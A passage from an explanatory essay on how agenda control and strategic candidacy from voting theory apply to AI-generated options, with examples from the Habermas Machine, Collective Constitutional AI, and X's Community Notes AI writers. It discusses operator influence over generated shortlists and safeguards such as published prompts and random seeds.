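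Real people could still check the final result, which takes much less work than finding it. Once simulated voters have picked a winner, an organizer could draw 600 people at random from the population and 200 fresh statements from the generator. Each person would say which of the 200 they prefer to the winner, and the organizer would calculate whether any coalition among the 600 could block the winner. By the same argument as for the algorithm, a statement outside the ε-core for ε = 0.1 would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time, however badly the simulated voters had represented the real ones. An acceptable statement might also fail by chance, and the organizer would then have to try another. The test takes 120,000 comparisons, or 200 per person, which is tedious but possible.

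## Who controls which options are generated

An organizer who tests a winning statement against 200 fresh ones learns how it compares with the rest of the generator's output. But whoever set up the generator also determined what the fresh statements would be like, so the test cannot reveal a bias that affects all of them. Political scientists have studied this kind of power, called agenda control, since the 1970s. They found that it can be almost unlimited even when everyone votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly.

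### Dividing 100 units by majority vote

Three people divide 100 units by majority vote, and each wants as many units as possible. They begin with an almost equal division. An agenda setter then makes one proposal after another, and the group chooses by vote between each one and the current division.

| Current division | Proposal | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| (33, 33, 34) | (50, 50, 0) | Persons 1 and 2 |
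| (50, 50, 0) | (75, 0, 25) | Persons 1 and 3 |
| (75, 0, 25) | (98, 2, 0) | Persons 1 and 2 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and person 1 ends up with 98 units. If the group can also throw units away, (0, 3, 1) then beats (98, 2, 0) because persons 2 and 3 each gain a unit, and everyone ends up with far less than at the start.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey proved a general theorem of this kind. The alternatives are points in a space of two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Unless some point is unbeaten, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences. He noted that an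 agenda can reach almost any point, including points that every voter likes less than some other point.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what the setter needs in order to have this much power:

- The setter knows everyone's preferences.
- At each vote, people choose the option they prefer, however small the difference, and do not look ahead.
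- The setter may make any number of proposals, in any order, and they may differ as much as the setter likes.

The original division would beat both (75, 0, 25) and (98, 2, 0), because persons 2 and 3 do better under it. So if person 2 knows that these proposals are coming, person 2 has a good reason to reject (50, 50, 0) and keep 33 units. Accepting it would leave person 2 dependent on person 3, who by then has nothing to gain from stopping (98, 2, 0).

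Rules about the order of voting also help. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally includes the status quo in the last vote, so a proposal has to beat it directly. Person 1 could then get at most 66 units, by offering person 2 the other 34.

Feld and colleagues also show that it is harder to move a result away from the center of opinion than toward it. In two dimensions, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with at most half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the yolk is small, the setter needs a very long series of proposals, or one that jumps wildly back and forth, to reach an extreme result.

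Repeated AI training meets several of McKelvey's conditions. Annotators compare the responses in front of them and know nothing about later rounds, so they cannot look ahead. A reward model predicts their preferences, and new proposals take almost no effort to generate. However, developers usually fit a reward to many comparisons, whereas in McKelvey's agenda only the latest winner matters. The Habermas Machine has a safeguard similar to the parliamentary one, because its participants make a final choice between the revised statement and the original winner. A majority can therefore reject a worse revision, though the original winner also came from a generated shortlist.

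### Losing candidates who change the winner

Candidates can influence an election by deciding whether to stand. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, asked whether a better voting rule could prevent this. They considered every rule that picks one winner from the candidates who stand, using only the voters' preferences about those candidates. They required unanimity, meaning that a candidate whom all voters like best must win. They also looked for candidate stability, meaning that when every candidate stands, no loser can change the winner by withdrawing.

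With three or more potential candidates, the only rule with both properties is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favorite always wins. The proof uses Arrow's theorem indirectly, because a candidate-stable rule need not follow any social ranking. The first step is to show that it does follow one when all voters have the same three candidates at the top. The second is to show that the same voter must be the dictator in all such cases and in every other case.

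A 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* gives an example in which a candidate who cannot win can still decide who does. Three voters rank the candidates in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. They vote first between a and b, and then between the winner and c. Voters who look ahead know that a would lose to c and that b would beat c, so voter 1 supports b in the first round, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one. Candidate c will therefore withdraw if c prefers a to b.

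By the theorem, such a case exists for every rule that is not a dictatorship, but it does not arise in every election. If the rule elects a Condorcet winner, no loser can change the result by withdrawing, because the winner still beats everyone who remains. When such a case does arise, strategic decisions about standing can produce a winner whom every voter likes less than someone who stayed out, as happens in one of the draft's examples.

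People who propose options face similar incentives. The draft cites a 1978 result by Dutta and Pattanaik that proposers sometimes do better by not proposing their favorite option. *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, by Eraslan and McLennan, extends the framework to rules that can return several winners.

A generated text has no interests and cannot decide to withdraw. The person who runs the generator can make that decision for every text at once, which gives them more power than any single candidate in the theorem.

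### What the operator of a generator can decide

Suppose a system has drafted 64 statements and an odd number of people will vote on four of them. Each person ranks the statements without ties, and the system's operator can predict these rankings. Under any rule that elects Condorcet winners, a statement wins if it beats each of the other three finalists in a head-to-head majority vote. The operator can make any statement win if it beats at least three of the other 63, by choosing three that it beats as the other finalists.

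At least 59 of the 64 drafts pass this test, whatever the voters think. To see why, suppose that six drafts each beat no more than two others. Together they would have at most 12 victories. But six drafts have 15 pairings among themselves, and each pairing has a winner, so this is impossible, and at most five drafts can fail. The operator can choose almost any result, and participants who see only four finalists could not tell. (The Habermas Machine's finalists are instead the winners of simulated elections.)

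An operator can also influence the result without choosing the candidates by hand. The model's weights determine how often it writes each kind of answer. The prompt changes those frequencies, and filters remove some answers before anyone sees them.

Sampling settings also affect which options are generated. Suppose a model's answers take one of three positions with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the first word determines which. An engineer might lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 only to get tidier prose, but this changes the probabilities to 78, 20 and 2 percent. The chance that a batch of 16 answers contains the third position then falls from 81 to 30 percent.

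Measuring how far real generators lean politically is hard. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides evidence from Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their language model published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters each scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

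A slant in the notes' wording or sources could explain this difference. But X labels the notes as AI-written, so right-leaning raters may trust them less for that reason, and the study does not show which explanation is correct. The simulated conservatives' dislike of a model's compromises on abortion fits the same pattern, though a language model wrote their opinions as well as the compromises.

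### Choosing the sampling distribution

Since the generator is unavoidable, somebody has to choose the sampling distribution D. The obvious choice is to treat all alternatives equally, which voting theorists call neutrality and most voting rules satisfy. Chooi and colleagues point out that a neutral rule in effect gives every alternative the same weight, so with infinitely many alternatives, D would be uniform.

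To show what can go wrong, they use an example in which the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 voters, 99 like only the number 0, and one likes only the number 1. The chance of drawing exactly 0 or 1 from a uniform distribution is zero, so the only two options anybody wants have no weight.

Suppose the voters break ties among the numbers they don't care about in a way that makes everyone rank 0.5 second. Then 0.5 has a Borda score of 1, because each voter prefers it to everything except a single point of zero weight. If the lone dissenter ranks 0 last, 0 scores only 0.99, so the Borda count elects 0.5, which nobody likes. The veto core also excludes 0 if the slack is below 0.01, because the dissenter prefers practically all of D to 0 and can block it alone.

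Giving every possible string equal weight would make the veto core useless for text in a different way. Nearly all strings are gibberish, and everyone prefers any coherent statement to gibberish. The statements that a coalition might prefer to a given coherent one would have almost no weight, so no coalition could block any coherent statement, even an insult.

Chooi and colleagues suggest that a base model, which has had no training on human feedback, might be neutral enough. They cite a 2024 study by Rozado in which base models seemed more politically moderate than models with further training. But a moderate average is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that answers at random would also look moderate on average. A base model's output also reflects the people who wrote its training data, who may not resemble the people affected by a decision. Developers could instead fine-tune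 a model for neutrality, but they would then have to decide what neutral means.

Another method, which Chooi and colleagues used in their experiments, is to write statements in the voices of randomly chosen participants. This gives every participant the same chance of supplying an option, but it can count a majority twice, once through its votes and once through its share of the statements.

Suppose 60 percent of people belong to one camp and 40 percent to another. Each camp likes its own statements best, then a compromise, then the other camp's statements. The generator imitates people from both camps in proportion to their numbers. One prompt is for the person's own opinion, and the other is for a statement everybody could accept.

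| | "Give your opinion" | "Find common ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp's statements | 54% | 30% |
| Smaller camp's statements | 36% | 20% |
| Compromise | 10% | 50% |
| What the veto core contains | The larger camp's statements | The compromise |

Under the first prompt, the larger camp can block the compromise because it prefers 54 percent of the output to it, and a camp with 60 percent of the voters needs to prefer only 40 percent. Under the second prompt, the smaller camp can block the larger camp's statements because it prefers 70 percent of the output to them, which is more than the 60 percent it needs. The result changes when the compromise makes up a third of the output. Neither prompt mentions either camp, and both produce output that imitates the population accurately, but combined with the votes they lead to opposite results.

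The last proposal from Chooi and colleagues weights alternatives by how much people value them. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the weight of alternative m is

$$D(m) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n u_i(m).$$

In the numbers example, 0 gets 99 percent of the weight and 1 gets the other 1 percent. The 99 voters can then block everything except 0, and the dissenter cannot block 0. In general, an alternative that people value more is harder to block.

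This is the most principled of the three but the hardest to carry out. It requires people's utilities for statements that nobody has written yet. It also assumes that people report their utilities honestly, although someone could gain by pretending to value only one statement. Imitating participants is more practical, if the organizers publish the prompt and check whether a different reasonable prompt gives the same winner. If the winners differ, the people affected should choose between the prompts, because no voting rule determines which prompt to use.

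### When the public writes the options

Polis avoids some of these problems because participants write the statements. To find common ground, it looks for statements with high approval in every cluster of participants who vote alike. Chooi and colleagues note that this protects only the clusters the software identified.

Suppose there are two clusters of 500 people, and each includes 50 wheelchair users. A proposal that all the wheelchair users oppose and everyone else supports has 90 percent approval in both clusters, so it looks like common ground. Under the veto core, any group can act together, whether or not the software recognizes it as a cluster. But the wheelchair users are only 100 people out of 1,000, so they could block only what they consider the worst tenth of the output, and less with slack.

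In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write principles for a language model, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans contributed more than 1,100 statements about how an AI system should behave and voted on one another's statements. The organizers supplied some statements to start the discussion and screened out unsuitable ones. They then took the statements with broad support across the opinion groups, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two responses.

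Conitzer and colleagues cite the project as a more principled way to obtain a constitution than Anthropic's first approach, which its developers described as fairly ad hoc. They also explain how training uses the principles. In one stage, the model repeatedly revises an answer to follow a principle from the list, and developers train it on the final versions. In another, a model reads two answers to a prompt along with some of the principles and estimates which answer fits the principles better. Developers then train a reward model on these estimates.

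In this arrangement, the public sets the standards for judging answers that come from a model or an existing dataset. Suppose people agree that an assistant should explain both sides of a dispute. If neither of two answers does this well, a judge applying the principle can only choose the less bad one. Asking the model to revise its answer can help, but only if the model is able to write a better one. The organizers also have influence when they reword the public's principles, since a small change in a principle can affect a very large number of comparisons.

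### Community Notes before and after AI writers

Community Notes allows a rare comparison because X admitted AI writers to a system that people had run for years. Until September 2025, human contributors wrote and rated all the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the new system, in which language models also write notes but only people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on X's Community Notes team, describe the result in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

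People and AI writers combined produced 86 percent more helpful notes per day in September 2026 than in September 2025. AI writers probably explain much of the increase, though a simple comparison over time cannot rule out other causes. The team's own Community Writer, the largest AI writer, wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22 percent of the ratings.

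Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, but raters see its notes only after its 50 most recent drafts pass three automatic tests. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must be free of abuse. For the third test, a model trained on earlier notes and ratings predicts how helpful people would find the drafts. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes, and 19 of those remain active.

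Afterwards, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate. This is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes (with some exceptions for notes that few people rated). An AI writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can write 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can write the maximum of 500. On average, 10.4 percent of a human writer's notes are helpful and 9.0 percent are unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4 percent. X therefore holds prolific AI writers to a much higher standard than people.

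The Community Writer also does a lot of selection before anyone votes. The table covers four weeks of the largest of its main feeds, which includes a post even if only one user has questioned it.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Selected as worth a note | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Note found helpful | 946 |

Most of these posts presumably needed no correction. But the first filter also removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed for which people had written a helpful note. Another filter compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a pattern from the failures. This saves raters' time, but it could make the notes more alike, because past raters' tastes determine what future raters see.

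Speed adds to the Community Writer's influence. When it and another writer both propose a note, its note comes first 60 percent of the time. Li and Bakker explain that earlier notes collect more ratings, and that the scoring algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. An early note therefore has an advantage over an equally good later one.

Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent have only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI-written notes and felt no need to write their own. But some people may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because a machine is usually faster. For another 30 percent of posts with a helpful note, people wrote every proposal, so human writers still reach posts that the AI writers miss.

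People can also try to manipulate what the AI writes about. Users' requests determine which posts enter the feeds, and one of the Community Writer's two models receives the sources that users suggest most often. An organized group could therefore promote both a post for the AI to write about and a source for it to use. X makes this harder by considering how helpful a user's earlier requests were, and the group would still need ratings from people who usually disagree with it. But biased raters can manipulate the ratings too, according to a 2025 study cited in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026).

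### Nomination, amendment and published rules

Elections and legislatures have several safeguards against control over which options are offered. The most basic is open nomination. Community Notes comes close to this, since people can propose notes on any post and outsiders can run their own AI writers. Ordinary RLHF has a partial counterpart when annotators write answers themselves. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting evaluators state a preference by writing the response they want. This would add options that the model rarely produces, though writing a good answer takes much longer than choosing one.

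Letting people amend the options is harder to reproduce. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that suggestions made them more helpful, especially suggestions that challenged the main claim. The model often incorporated factual corrections and extra context, but rarely incorporated judgments about whether a post needed a note.

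Contributors to Collaborative Notes can suggest changes, but the model decides which to adopt, whereas legislators vote on each amendment. Contributors can only reject the whole note through their ratings, and an unhelpful rating prompts a new version. A process closer to legislative amendment would put the contributor's version and the model's version to a vote. That would require more ratings, which are already scarce. De and colleagues identify low participation as a main reason collaborative notes reach helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone.

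Developers of a general model could also borrow the parliamentary rule about the final vote. After several rounds of training, they would ask people to compare the new model's answers directly with the original model's. If most people preferred the original answers, the developers would not adopt the new model, even if it had won every intermediate comparison. This would prevent a series of small improvements from ending in something most people consider worse, as in the division of the 100 units.

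Published rules are the easiest voting safeguard to apply to AI. X has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, as well as the algorithm that scores the ratings. A published constitution reveals less, because it covers how a model should judge answers but not how developers sampled or filtered them. For a generated shortlist, organizers could publish the model, prompt, filters, sampling settings and random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. If they committed to the seed before seeing any drafts, others could rerun the generator and check that nobody had picked the finalists by hand. With a closed model, an independent auditor would have to run this check.
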